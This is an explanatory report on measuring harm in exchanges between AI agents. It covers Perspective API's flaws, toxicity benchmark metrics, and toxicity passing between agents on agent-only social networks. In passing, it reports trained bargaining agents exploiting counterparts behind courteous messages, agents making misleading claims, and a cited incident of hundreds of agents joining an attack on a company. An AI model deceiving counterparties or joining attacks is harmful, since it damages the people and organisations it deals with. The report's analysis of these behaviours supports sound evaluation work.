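# Toxicity Scores for Interactions Between AI Agents, and the Limits of Measuring Harm by Proxy

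## Interactions, harm and proxies

A toxicity score for an interaction between AI agents estimates how harmful the interaction was. Researchers compute these scores in simulated markets and in trials of agent teams, and the operator of a real system could use them to decide which exchanges to block or send to a person for review. In content moderation, "toxicity" refers to rude, abusive or hateful text, but in some recent work on populations of agents it refers to the chance that an exchange the system let through did damage. An exchange can score high on one measure and low on the other. Both measures rely on a proxy, something observable that stands in for the harm, because nobody can observe the harm itself at the moment of scoring.

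### Why evaluators score the interaction

In this report, an AI agent is a large language model (LLM, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word) together with software that turns its output into actions, such as placing an order or running code, and feeds the results back to it. A multi-agent system is a set of such agents that affect one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, describes some common layouts, such as an orchestrator that hands sub-tasks to specialists, a swarm that works on one shared problem, or a set of agents with separate standing jobs that interact where those jobs overlap. An interaction is one exchange between two or more agents, such as a message and its reply, a trade or a delegated task.

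Most safety work roughly follows the simpler approach of testing each agent once and scoring nothing afterwards. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* calls the usual methods "pointwise" because they govern how one model responds to one input.

The concern in that 2025 paper is the gap between such compliance by individual models and what a network of compliant models does.

Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". In one of their invented examples, two agents respond to a power cut. The agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but cannot yet carry a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as usual. Demand surges and the substation fails again. An evaluator who tested only the first agent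 would find its report accurate, and would find the fault only by also looking at how the second agent used the report.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves formally that combining safe agents does not always produce a safe system. It defines a system as unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a forbidden set, and then constructs two agents. The first never requests anything. The second, running alone, halts on every input without making a forbidden request. Both are therefore safe in isolation, but a matching pair of them is unsafe when run together. The proof does not establish how often real agents become unsafe when combined.

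That requires observation, and *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) describes a plausible mechanism for joint harm. Agents in a team tend to keep to their assigned tasks even when they observe a harmful outcome that they would have stepped in to prevent if working alone. Developers often want agents to keep to their tasks, since an agent that takes initiative outside its job can also do damage. In a team, though, this can leave no agent responsible for the safety of the whole. A real case of joint harm occurred in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep isolated from one another took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

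However, not every failure in a multi-agent system depends on interaction. A model that would leak a password on its own will probably leak it in a team as well. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security research on multi-agent systems, warns against mistaking such failures for products of interaction. Comparing the system with the same model working alone helps to tell them apart. Often a failure has both kinds of cause. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The agent can make that error alone, but the rush orders, the rearranged factory and the fleet of hired trucks follow only when other agents accept the figure.

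The interaction is also a convenient unit for practical reasons. It contains both the offer and the acceptance, gives somebody a chance to refuse, and recurs often enough for averages to be meaningful. But some harm spans several interactions. Reid and colleagues imagine a stock-keeping agent that splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999 to stay under another agent's $10,000 approval limit. Each purchase looks ordinary, and the lost bulk discounts appear only across the series. *SoK* therefore uses the complete execution as its unit of analysis. Scores for single interactions are best understood as covering local harm, and patterns across a whole run need a separate measure.

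### Two meanings of toxicity

Suppose a small company uses a buyer agent to find someone to remove duplicate entries from a customer list, and a seller agent offers to do it for $400.

In one version of the exchange, the seller agent calls the buyer agent an idiot for asking about a discount, but the deal still goes through at the ordinary price and the buyer gets back a clean list. In another version, the seller agent thanks the buyer agent for its thoughtful questions, promises excellent results and takes the $400 for a service that does nothing.

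Message toxicity is a classifier's score, usually from 0 to 1, for how rude, abusive or hateful a piece of text is. The insult scores high on it and the courteous fraud scores close to zero. The probability of harm is an estimate of how likely the exchange was to leave someone worse off, and on this measure the order should reverse. Neither result is a malfunction. The classifier answers a question about wording, and the buyer's loss lies in the relation between what the buyer paid and what it received. (The insult is harmless only under the conditions of the example. If a person reads the log, or if later agents pick up the abusive tone, it may cost something after all.)

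An experiment has produced something close to the courteous fraud. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had LLM agents bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each agent had a reservation price, beyond which it would do better on the open market. If the seller can sell a bag of rice elsewhere for $1.00 and the buyer can buy one elsewhere for $2.00, any price in between benefits both, and they have a $1.00 surplus to divide. In each round, both sides sent a message and a numerical offer. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask, the deal closed at the midpoint between the two.

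The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its own share of the surplus. Under one of two training methods, the trained seller raised the price by an average of 0.47 of the surplus, which took the mean price above the buyer's reservation price. The unaltered buyer would have done better not to deal. In a separate variant, one model learned both roles by bargaining against itself. The researchers show an exchange from this variant in which the messages are almost the same bland pleasantries as before training, while the offers go past the other side's limit. They ran no toxicity classifier on these messages, but one that sees only the wording would have very little evidence of the change in the offers.

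The same experiments give some reason to doubt that dishonesty is the better thing to measure. Across five untrained models, agents that knew both reservation prices routinely made misleading claims to opponents that knew only their own. An LLM judge gave the informed agents average honesty scores between 1.01 and 1.26, on a scale from 0 to 4 where 2 is neutral. Yet informed sellers ended up with only about 28% to 42% of the surplus, so their misleading claims did not get them the larger share. Tone, honesty and loss did not track one another in this setting, so a score for one cannot simply stand in for another.

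### Proxies and ground truth

Miceli-Barone and colleagues could calculate the buyer's loss exactly because they had drawn the reservation prices themselves. That loss is ground truth, meaning the fact, or the best available record of it, used to check a proxy. Their LLM judge was also given both true prices. A monitor in a live market would normally have neither and would need to rely on the transcript, a refund request, a failed check or the amount of work somebody had to redo.

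The two meanings of toxicity lack ground truth for different reasons. Whether the $400 service worked is a matter of fact, but the fact may come to light weeks later, or never, if nobody inspects the list. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) describes this situation in its SWARM simulation framework, where each interaction has a true value of +1 (beneficial) or −1 (harmful) that an evaluator in deployment cannot observe. People who have read every word of a message still disagree about whether it is abusive, so waiting will not settle that question. Paying for inspections can improve a harm estimate, but asking more people to read an insult will mostly give a better picture of their disagreement.

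### Probability, expected value and conditional average

Three pieces of arithmetic recur in work on the second meaning.

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely something is. If p is the probability that an interaction was beneficial, and the only alternative is that it was harmful, then the probability of harm is 1 − p. An interaction with p = 0.7 was either beneficial or harmful, and the probability that it was harmful is 0.3.

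An expected value is an average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a good trade gains the buyer $2 and a bad one costs it $1, a trade with p = 0.7 has an expected value of 0.7 × $2 − 0.3 × $1 = $1.10. The buyer would average $1.10 per trade over many trades of this kind, though no single trade yields that amount.

A conditional average is an average over only the cases that meet some condition. Suppose a buyer agent receives ten offers and accepts four, with harm probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The six it refuses have a harm probability of 0.7 each. The average over all ten is 0.5, but the average given acceptance, written E[harm | accepted] with the bar read as "given", is 0.2. The second average depends on the buyer's choices as well as the seller's conduct, so it can fall because the buyer has become pickier, even if the offers are no less harmful.

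### From concept to number

This arithmetic does not define harm. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a framework from political science that separates four levels. The top level is the background concept, the loose family of things that people mean by a word such as "harm". The second is the systematized concept, or construct, which is an explicit definition tied to observable events. The third is the instrument, meaning the classifier, scoring rule or set of instructions for human raters that applies the definition. The last is the measurement, the number that the instrument returns.

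For the buyer and the seller, a construct might be "thirty days after the deal, the buyer's owner is financially worse off than they would have been without it". An instrument might combine refund requests with the result of an automatic check on the customer list, and the number it produces might be 0.3. Each step involves a choice that somebody could dispute.

The first choice is whose loss counts and for how long. The thirty-day definition leaves out the customers on the list, whose data the seller agent may have copied. That omission might be defensible, but only once it has been written down, and Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. The disagreement about harm is then hidden in the code, where people without technical training can hardly examine it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445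 LLM benchmarks, suggests that this habit is widespread. About half of the articles discussed whether their benchmark was valid, and nearly all had at least one weakness. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which summarises the same review, more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition or none. The review drew mainly on academic conferences, so it is weaker evidence about tests that companies build for themselves.

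Harm can be well defined and still be measured badly. Only buyers who notice a problem request refunds, so the most skilful fraud may produce the fewest requests. A scoring rule can also weight harms wrongly, for example by counting a late delivery as heavily as a worthless one.

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) recommends stating every measurement task in the form "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". The last two terms specify which cases the measurement covers. The bargaining experiments, for example, used ten groceries and household goods that cost a few dollars each, so their loss rate is weak evidence about agents that negotiate office leases.

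Finally, people can misread a score of 0.3 as a 30% chance of harm. Unless someone has compared such scores with outcomes, it may only mean that the interaction ranks above one scored 0.2. Wallach and colleagues offer several ways to test a measure, and two suit this example well. Discriminant validity means that the measure does not track things it is not supposed to capture. If a harm score rises and falls with rudeness over the same set of trades, it is probably measuring rudeness. Predictive validity means that the measure predicts related events that were not used to compute it, such as the buyer's owner dropping the seller a month later.

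Wallach and colleagues argue that checking the score against a labelled dataset, which is often treated as enough, covers only one narrow sense of validity, because the labels are themselves the product of an instrument. They are surely right about rudeness, where a label records somebody's judgement. Their objection is weaker for the $400 service, because an inspector can open the list and count the duplicates, although someone must first have decided that duplicates are what matters. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that faults of this sort accumulated in a single tool, the classifier that became the de facto standard for scoring the toxicity of text.

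## Scoring the toxicity of a message

That classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has offered for free since 2017. Other programs send it a short text over the internet and get back a score. Newspapers have used it to manage comment sections, social scientists to study arguments on Twitter, and AI developers to check what their language models write. Hartmann and colleagues report that at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026, but many published toxicity figures come from it and are hard to interpret without knowing how it works.

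### From text to number

*Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, from Jigsaw's Perspective API, defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Besides the main toxicity score, the API returns scores for narrower attributes: severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. It covers 18 languages.

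Jigsaw had people rate comments and trained a neural network to imitate the ratings, rather than writing this definition into the software as a set of rules. A copy of its documentation on the site Modsys describes the procedure. Between three and ten raters tag each comment, and the comment's label is the share who called it toxic, so six out of ten gives 0.6. The training program then runs the network on millions of comments, from sources such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, and adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to the labels. When a new message arrives, the network performs the same calculation and returns a number between 0 and 1.

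The score is therefore something like a forecast of a vote. Perspective's documentation, as a thread on GitHub quotes it, uses almost the same insult that the seller agent used in the $400 sale. "You are an idiot" may score 0.8, with the explanation that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. (Hartmann and colleagues deny that the scores support so literal a reading.)

These votes are often split. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. A label of 0.5 can belong to a mild comment that everyone finds borderline, or to one that half the raters find vile and the other half find harmless. With only three raters, the label can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

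To count toxic messages, a researcher picks a cut-off, commonly from 0.5 to 0.7, and calls every message that scores above it toxic. Of three messages that score 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, all three count as toxic at 0.5, two at 0.6 and one at 0.7. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often do not report which cut-off they used. Software for comment sections may use a higher one. The default in the documentation in Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* is 0.8, and a commenter whose comment scores above that gets a warning and a chance to rephrase before the comment goes to a human moderator. This is close to what Jigsaw intended. On its research site, Conversation AI, Jigsaw advises against fully automatic moderation because the models make too many errors.

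Detoxify, from the company Unitary, is the most widely used open alternative. Anyone can download it and run it on their own machine, so the model cannot change without the user's knowledge. Unitary trained it on comments from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Its page on PyPI, an index of Python software, lists results close to those of the top entries: 98.64% against 98.86% in the 2018 competition and 93.74% against 94.73% in the 2019 one. But Detoxify learned what counts as toxic from Jigsaw's labels, so its agreement with Perspective about a message is rather weak evidence that either is right.

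### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) turned this comment classifier into a test for language models called *RealToxicityPrompts*. They collected 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, taking 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt, which a model continues 25 times because language models pick their words partly at random. Each continuation is up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and Perspective scores all of them.

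The researchers summarised the scores in two ways. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of each prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. An invented set of three prompts with four continuations each, instead of 25, is enough to show how both are calculated.

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest score | At least one at 0.5 or more |
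|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.60 | yes |
| B | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40 | 0.40 | no |
| C | 0.20, 0.90, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.90 | yes |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.60 + 0.40 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.63. The probability of toxicity is 2/3, or 0.67. Yet only a quarter of the continuations (three of twelve) are toxic by the same cut-off. Someone who read "toxicity 0.67" in one paper and "toxicity 0.25" in another could not tell that both described the same twelve texts.

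The chance of at least one toxic continuation rises with the number of tries. If a model writes something toxic in 2.7% of its continuations, whatever the prompt, that chance is about 0.13 in five tries and 1 − 0.973²⁵, or about 0.50, in 25. For prompts that were not themselves toxic, Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-3 had a 0.50 probability of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25, and an expected maximum toxicity score of 0.52. For toxic prompts, the figures were 0.87 and 0.75. These results are old, and both are worst-case measures, so they did not mean that half of GPT-3's text was toxic. Evaluators sometimes need a worst-case measure, for example when a single abusive message to a customer would do the damage.

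*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the large public benchmark HELM, uses the simpler proportion. Its toxic fraction is the number of outputs that Perspective flags, divided by the total number of outputs. In the worked example, Perspective flags one of three outputs, so the toxic fraction is 1/3. The flagged output completes a sentence about a politician's father with the words "son of an immigrant grocer", which seems unlikely to make anyone leave a discussion.

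One odd example proves little, but false alarms matter more when real abuse is rare. If one text in 1,000 is abusive and the classifier flags it along with 1% of the harmless texts, about ten of every eleven flagged texts are harmless. Toxicity rates were close to zero in most of HELM's scenarios, and abuse is probably also rare in working messages between agents.

### What the score captures

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it alongside other classifiers and 18 criticised it. The remaining 140 relied on it as a measuring instrument, so its errors carry over into their findings. Among those, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data, in some cases for models later evaluated with Perspective.

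The problems start with the labels. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires both rudeness and a likelihood of driving someone away, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for raters required only one or the other. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), a study of language models as raters, includes a rating form with similar wording. The form lists "hateful, aggressive, disrespectful" and then adds "or otherwise very likely to make a user leave a discussion".

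The difference affects which messages count as toxic. A crude joke between old friends is rude, but neither of them will leave. A calm message that mentions where somebody's children go to school may well end the conversation, even though it is polite. Both messages count as toxic under the "or" but not under the "and". The "or" is arguably better for the second message, but a reader who goes by the published definition will still misunderstand the score.

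The claim that toxic messages make people leave a discussion is also shaky. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, and an observational study in which toxic conversations on Twitter drew more replies than others. This does not quite refute Jigsaw, because a feed is different from a discussion, and the person under attack may leave while others stay to watch. But in that case the effect depends on who is reading, which a single score for the text cannot express. The idea is even harder to apply to AI agents, since an agent instructed to buy a service need not leave because the seller was rude.

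Perspective also scores each text in isolation, without the speaker, the target or the rest of the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues list the usual errors of such scoring: it rates replies that object to hate speech as hateful, treats slurs that a group has reclaimed as attacks, and misses hatred that takes background knowledge to recognize. Agents also have their own jargon. A coding agent that tells another to "kill the child process" is asking it to stop a program, but a classifier trained on newspaper comments might well give the sentence a high toxicity score.

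The system also scored only the first 501 characters of each input, some 80 or 90 English words, a limit the published documentation did not mention. An agent handing over a task will often write more than that, and an insult past the limit would not affect the score. An evaluator can split a long message into pieces and score each one, but must then decide how to combine the scores. Taking the highest makes long messages look worse than short ones because they have more pieces, just as 25 continuations look worse than five.

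Text from a machine may differ from the training comments in other ways too. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) questions whether Perspective gives meaningful scores for generated language that differs greatly from those comments in length, topic or style. Gehman and colleagues had already found a hint of this when three of them judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts and compared their judgements with Perspective's. Agreement was 88% on the web documents and 80% on the GPT-2 texts, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples are small, and GPT-2 wrote much less fluently than current models do, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide.

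How much these problems matter depends on the task. On the comments it was built for, the version of Perspective that Gehman and colleagues used had an AUC of 0.97, which means that a randomly chosen toxic comment outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 97% of the time. Hartmann and colleagues point out that good results of this sort mostly show that the tool agrees with Jigsaw's own labelling scheme. On tweets by members of the US Congress that people had coded for political incivility, the best F1 at any cut-off was only 0.33. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really belong to the category) and recall (the share of the category that the tool flags), and it equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A tool that finds a third of the uncivil tweets, and is right about a third of those it flags, scores 0.33. This result is strong evidence against using Perspective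 to measure incivility. It is weaker evidence about how well Perspective measures rudeness, because political incivility is a different construct.

Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, found an even lower F1 of 0.08 on 250 test sentences they wrote and rated themselves. They designed most of the sentences to get past the tool, and kept 15 of the 25 in each category only after checking that the score fell where they wanted it. The 0.08 is therefore almost no guide to performance on ordinary text. The individual examples are more useful. A blackmailer's offer to keep a secret "as long as you do what I tell you" scored 0.12, while "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave" scored 0.67. Perspective also rated as toxic all 18 of the harmless sentences that contained a swear word. It seems to rely heavily on vocabulary, and the courteous fraud exploits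 this weakness.

Vocabulary also explains some of the bias. Early versions rated sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, and Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces this to skewed labels on the training comments that named a race, religion or gender. People who write such words online are often attacking the group they name, so a network can learn to treat the word itself as toxic. Jigsaw's slides for the Data Council conference show a naively trained model giving a score of 0.82 to the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." Jigsaw published the problem and made it the subject of the 2019 competition, from which one of Detoxify's models comes.

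Hartmann and colleagues also cite studies in which Perspective overrated the toxicity of African-American English and German text, and one in which it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. Outsiders can measure these disparities but cannot determine their cause, because Jigsaw never documented who its raters were.

### Silent retraining

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without numbering the versions. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts texts with Perspective in February 2023. The texts had not changed since 2020, but about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The paper reports a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, although its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.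 Of the 25,000 full sentences originally scored in the top quarter of the scale, only about 5,000 remained there.

Comparing new scores with old ones can be misleading. A summary of the study by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of GPT-3, whose expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62 solely because the same text was rescored. A developer who tested a new model in 2023 and got 0.68 would think it less toxic than GPT-3 if they used the published score of 0.75, but more toxic if they rescored GPT-3's old text.

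HELM had the same problem within about six months of its launch, because its maintainers scored each model when they added it and did not update the score afterwards. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models. The toxic fraction changed for only 13 models, but 24 changed rank, because a model's rank also depends on the other models' scores. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. The least toxic models mostly kept their ranks. Many of them came from Cohere, the AI company where the researchers worked, though the rescoring did not depend on the researchers' judgement.

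None of this shows that the later version was worse. Slurs and coded language change, and a classifier frozen in 2017 would have become less accurate, so Jigsaw had good reason to retrain. But users had no way to name the version they had used or to go back to it. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest an easy safeguard for benchmarks: keep a fixed set of texts and score it again with each new model. If those scores change, every older model needs rescoring.

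### Why researchers kept using it

HELM acknowledges many of these faults, including that its toxicity test lacks context and a precise definition. It chose Perspective because other researchers had examined it so thoroughly, preferring a tool with well-known limits to newer classifiers that might be better but had hardly been tested. This is a reasonable argument, and a better one than popularity, because users can allow for errors they know about. But silent retraining weakens it, because the known limits are those of the version that was tested, and users may be getting a different one.

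The alternatives to Perspective were also not obviously better. *Why So Toxic* (2022), a study of chatbots, notes that Perspective outperformed rivals such as HateSonar. The researchers compared its scores with their own majority votes before judging it accurate enough for their purpose. Hartmann and colleagues, who criticise Perspective, report that it performed very poorly on hate speech in real-world data but still beat the academic models. They also admit that their criticism favours secretive competitors. Jigsaw published model cards, training data and evaluations of its own bias, which gave critics evidence they would not have about a company that published nothing.

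Perspective also became popular because it was free, fast and familiar. As late as January 2026, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) used it to grade seven language models, citing its range of categories and its standing in academic research.

### After the shutdown

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes Perspective's closure to progress in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity tool, and offers users no direct help in switching to another. From January 2027, nobody will be able to score a new text with Perspective or check an old score. RealToxicityPrompts will still exist as a collection of prompts, but a model released in 2027 cannot be scored on the same scale as the benchmark's published results.

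Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective to preserve what scores they could. Their archive holds scores for 5.9 million texts, including 198,231 records from RealToxicityPrompts. Each record carries six attribute scores and the time of the query, which is the closest thing to a version number that Perspective allows. The archive does not contain the texts themselves, which researchers must fetch from the original datasets. With the texts and the scores, the developer of a new classifier can see where it differs from Perspective, but not which of the two is right. Hartmann and colleagues want people to use the archive for historical comparison only.

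Many researchers now use several tools together. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of communities around a genre of video games, used Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, a classifier for offensive Chinese and four LLMs, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. A general language model is the obvious replacement for Perspective, and early evidence was mildly encouraging. When Piedras and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few examples and asked it to label their 250 sentences, it reached an F1 of 0.61. Its advantage shrank on 1,000 posts from an existing hate speech benchmark that wasn't designed to defeat Perspective, where GPT-3 scored 0.52 and Perspective 0.48.

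Hartmann and colleagues derive ten requirements for a successor from what went wrong.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A citable version behind every score |
| Validity | A stated construct, and the conditions under which it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Speaker, target and earlier messages as part of the input |
| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far people agree |
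| Multilinguality | Separate tests and results for each language |
| Independence | Open-source code, no controlling company, and no tool that grades what it helped to train |
| Transparency | Open weights, training data and rating instructions |
| Legitimacy | A definition worked out with the communities concerned, with their disagreements on record |
| Accountability | Continuous outside audits, and published corrections |
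| Sustainability | Several funders, so that one withdrawal does not end the service |

Hartmann and colleagues find no available classifier that meets even the first two requirements together. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and, according to its own documentation, rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its thirteen categories are fixed and OpenAI can change the model behind the service's name at any time, so evaluators would depend on OpenAI as they did on Jigsaw. Guard models with public weights, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, accept a written policy as part of their input, which lets the evaluator define abuse. This is an improvement, but the definition is then part of a prompt, and people track prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models. Until something better exists, Hartmann and colleagues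 recommend human labels where possible, open models with fixed versions, and full disclosure of the settings and instructions given to any LLM that does the scoring.

The requirements come from the failures of one tool, and nobody has built a successor to test them on. The third requirement should be easier to meet for messages between agents than for social media, though, because the log of a multi-agent system already records who sent each message, to whom, and what came before it. A scorer that receives this context could correctly interpret a "child" as a running program, if someone has trained or instructed it to use the context.

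## How toxicity passes between agents

A classifier such as Perspective or Detoxify scores one message at a time. When agents reply to one another, a researcher can score both a message and its reply to study whether the first affected the second. The two scores alone do not establish influence, and the studies that have looked for it differ considerably in what they compare.

### Exposure, response, adoption and persistence

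Exposure is what an agent reads before it writes, and a single piece of it is called a stimulus. The response is what the agent writes next. Adoption occurs when exposure makes the response more toxic than it would otherwise have been, and persistence occurs when that increase lasts beyond the first response.

Suppose the buyer agent in the $400 sale receives an insult and answers with another. The log shows a toxic stimulus and a toxic response, but it does not show adoption, because the agent might insult everybody. Testing for adoption requires comparing the agent's replies to toxic messages with its replies to non-toxic ones.

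| Term | What the researcher has to compare |
|---|---|
| Exposure | What the agent really read, with what the researcher assumes it read |
| Response | The reply's score, with the scores of ordinary messages on the same subject |
| Adoption | Replies by the same agent in the same situation, with and without the toxic message |
| Persistence | The same two versions, several messages later |

Researchers cannot replay a conversation from a live platform with the insult removed. Those who work from logs have to compare different posts and agents, and assume that these are otherwise similar.

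### What platform logs show

*Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, 2026) examines whether agents adopt toxicity from one another on Chirper.ai, a social network launched in 2023 where every account is an AI agent. A person describes a character, and a language model then posts and comments as that character without further help. The researchers collected 10.42 million posts and comments from about 75,000 agents and kept the roughly 8 million in English. Two fairly old models, Nous-Capybara and GPT-3.5-Turbo, had written more than 80% of the platform's content.

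Chirper.ai does not document which posts it shows to each agent. The researchers tried to infer this from who followed whom, but the accounts an agent followed had no meaningful relation to what it liked or commented on. They therefore counted a post as a stimulus only if the agent commented on it, and treated the comment as the response. This is cautious, but it makes measured exposure depend on the agent's choice to reply, so an agent that reads a hostile post without commenting counts as unexposed.

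The researchers scored the texts with Detoxify and called the highest-scoring tenth toxic, however mild it was. An earlier study of the same platform, *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), found that over 97% of the content scored below 0.5, so the top tenth probably includes a lot of fairly harmless text. Coppolillo and colleagues report that they got the same findings with a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

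Their first result is a set of correlations between counts, where 1 means that two counts rise in perfect step. The number of toxic comments an agent wrote correlated at 0.749 with the number of toxic posts it had answered, and at 0.745 with the number of non-toxic ones. The number of *non-toxic* comments correlated even more strongly with the number of toxic posts answered, at 0.957, because counts like these mostly reflect how active an agent is.

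Activity also explains why agents that have answered more posts are more likely to have responded toxically at least once, with the probability reaching 1 after about 150 posts. This cumulative probability rises even if an agent's behavior never changes, just as the chance of a toxic continuation rises with the number of tries. An agent with a constant 3% chance of toxicity per comment would have a 99% chance of at least one toxic comment by its 150th.

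The curve was also significantly higher for toxic posts than for non-toxic ones, which is more informative because the number of comments cannot explain it. The subject of the thread might, since a quarrel about politics contains toxic posts and toxic comments whether or not either causes the other. Agents with hostile characters might also pick hostile posts to comment on. Coppolillo and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the characters' descriptions, and it found no explicit instruction to be toxic for about 68% of the agents that wrote toxic comments. About a third did have one, and a character can be quarrelsome without being told to write hate speech. The researchers also found no significant difference between the most toxic 5% of posts and the next 5%. They suggest that toxicity beyond some level has no further effect, but the result would also make sense if the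 subject mattered more than the wording.

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), which also covers Chirper.ai, found that agents there were less segregated by toxicity than people are in human networks. It counted an agent as toxic after a single post scoring above 0.5, a broad definition that 9,813 agents met. Hostile agents seeking each other out may therefore explain less of the toxicity that passes between agents on Chirper.ai than it would on a human network, but the subject of the thread could still be an explanation.

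Coppolillo and colleagues also define two rates for each agent. The Influence-Driven Toxic Response Rate (ITRR) is the number of toxic posts the agent answered with a toxic comment, divided by the number of toxic posts it answered. The Spontaneous Toxic Response Rate (STRR) is the share of the agent's toxic comments that were on non-toxic posts. Two invented agents that each answered 10 toxic posts and 40 non-toxic ones illustrate a difficulty.

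| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments on the 10 toxic posts | 4 | 1 |
| Toxic comments on the 40 non-toxic posts | 4 | 4 |
| ITRR | 4/10 = 0.4 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| STRR | 4/8 = 0.5 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

Both agents treat non-toxic posts the same way, and B has the higher "spontaneous" rate only because it reacts less to toxic posts. Across the platform, the two rates correlated at −0.814. Coppolillo and colleagues conclude that reactive and spontaneous agents pose different threats and need different safeguards. But the definitions themselves produce some of that correlation, so it is weak evidence for two kinds of agent. Dividing by the 40 non-toxic posts would give both agents a spontaneous rate of 0.1. For agent A, comparing 0.4 with 0.1 would then give a rough measure of adoption, though the objection about subject matter would still apply.

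The researchers could predict whether an agent had ever written a toxic comment using only the number of toxic posts it had answered. They were right about 87% of the time, while always guessing "yes" would have been right 61% of the time. They propose monitoring exposure as an early warning. A plain count of the agent's comments might work about as well, because a busy agent both answers more toxic posts and has more chances to write something toxic. This doesn't matter if an operator only wants a warning, but hiding toxic posts will reduce toxicity only if those posts are a cause of it.

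Moltbook, another social network for AI agents, attracted wide attention in early 2026. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from its first weeks. To measure toxicity, they started with 44,376 posts that two human experts had labelled. They turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped the labelled posts in each category into 20 clusters. They then gave each of 394,221 posts and 2.1 million comments the label of the nearest cluster. About 3.1% were labelled toxic, a category that covered harassment, insults, hate speech and demeaning language.

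Toxic comments cluster under toxic posts. Of the toxic comments, 29.8% were under a toxic post, though only 3.1% of all items were toxic. That is nearly ten times the share expected if comments fell under posts at random, although the exact figure for chance depends on how many comments toxic posts attract. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare the 29.8% with the 61.0% of safe comments that were under safe posts, and infer that toxic comments depend more on the commenter than on the post. The base rates are evidence against this inference, because 39.2% of all items were safe, which makes 61.0% only about one and a half times the share expected by chance.

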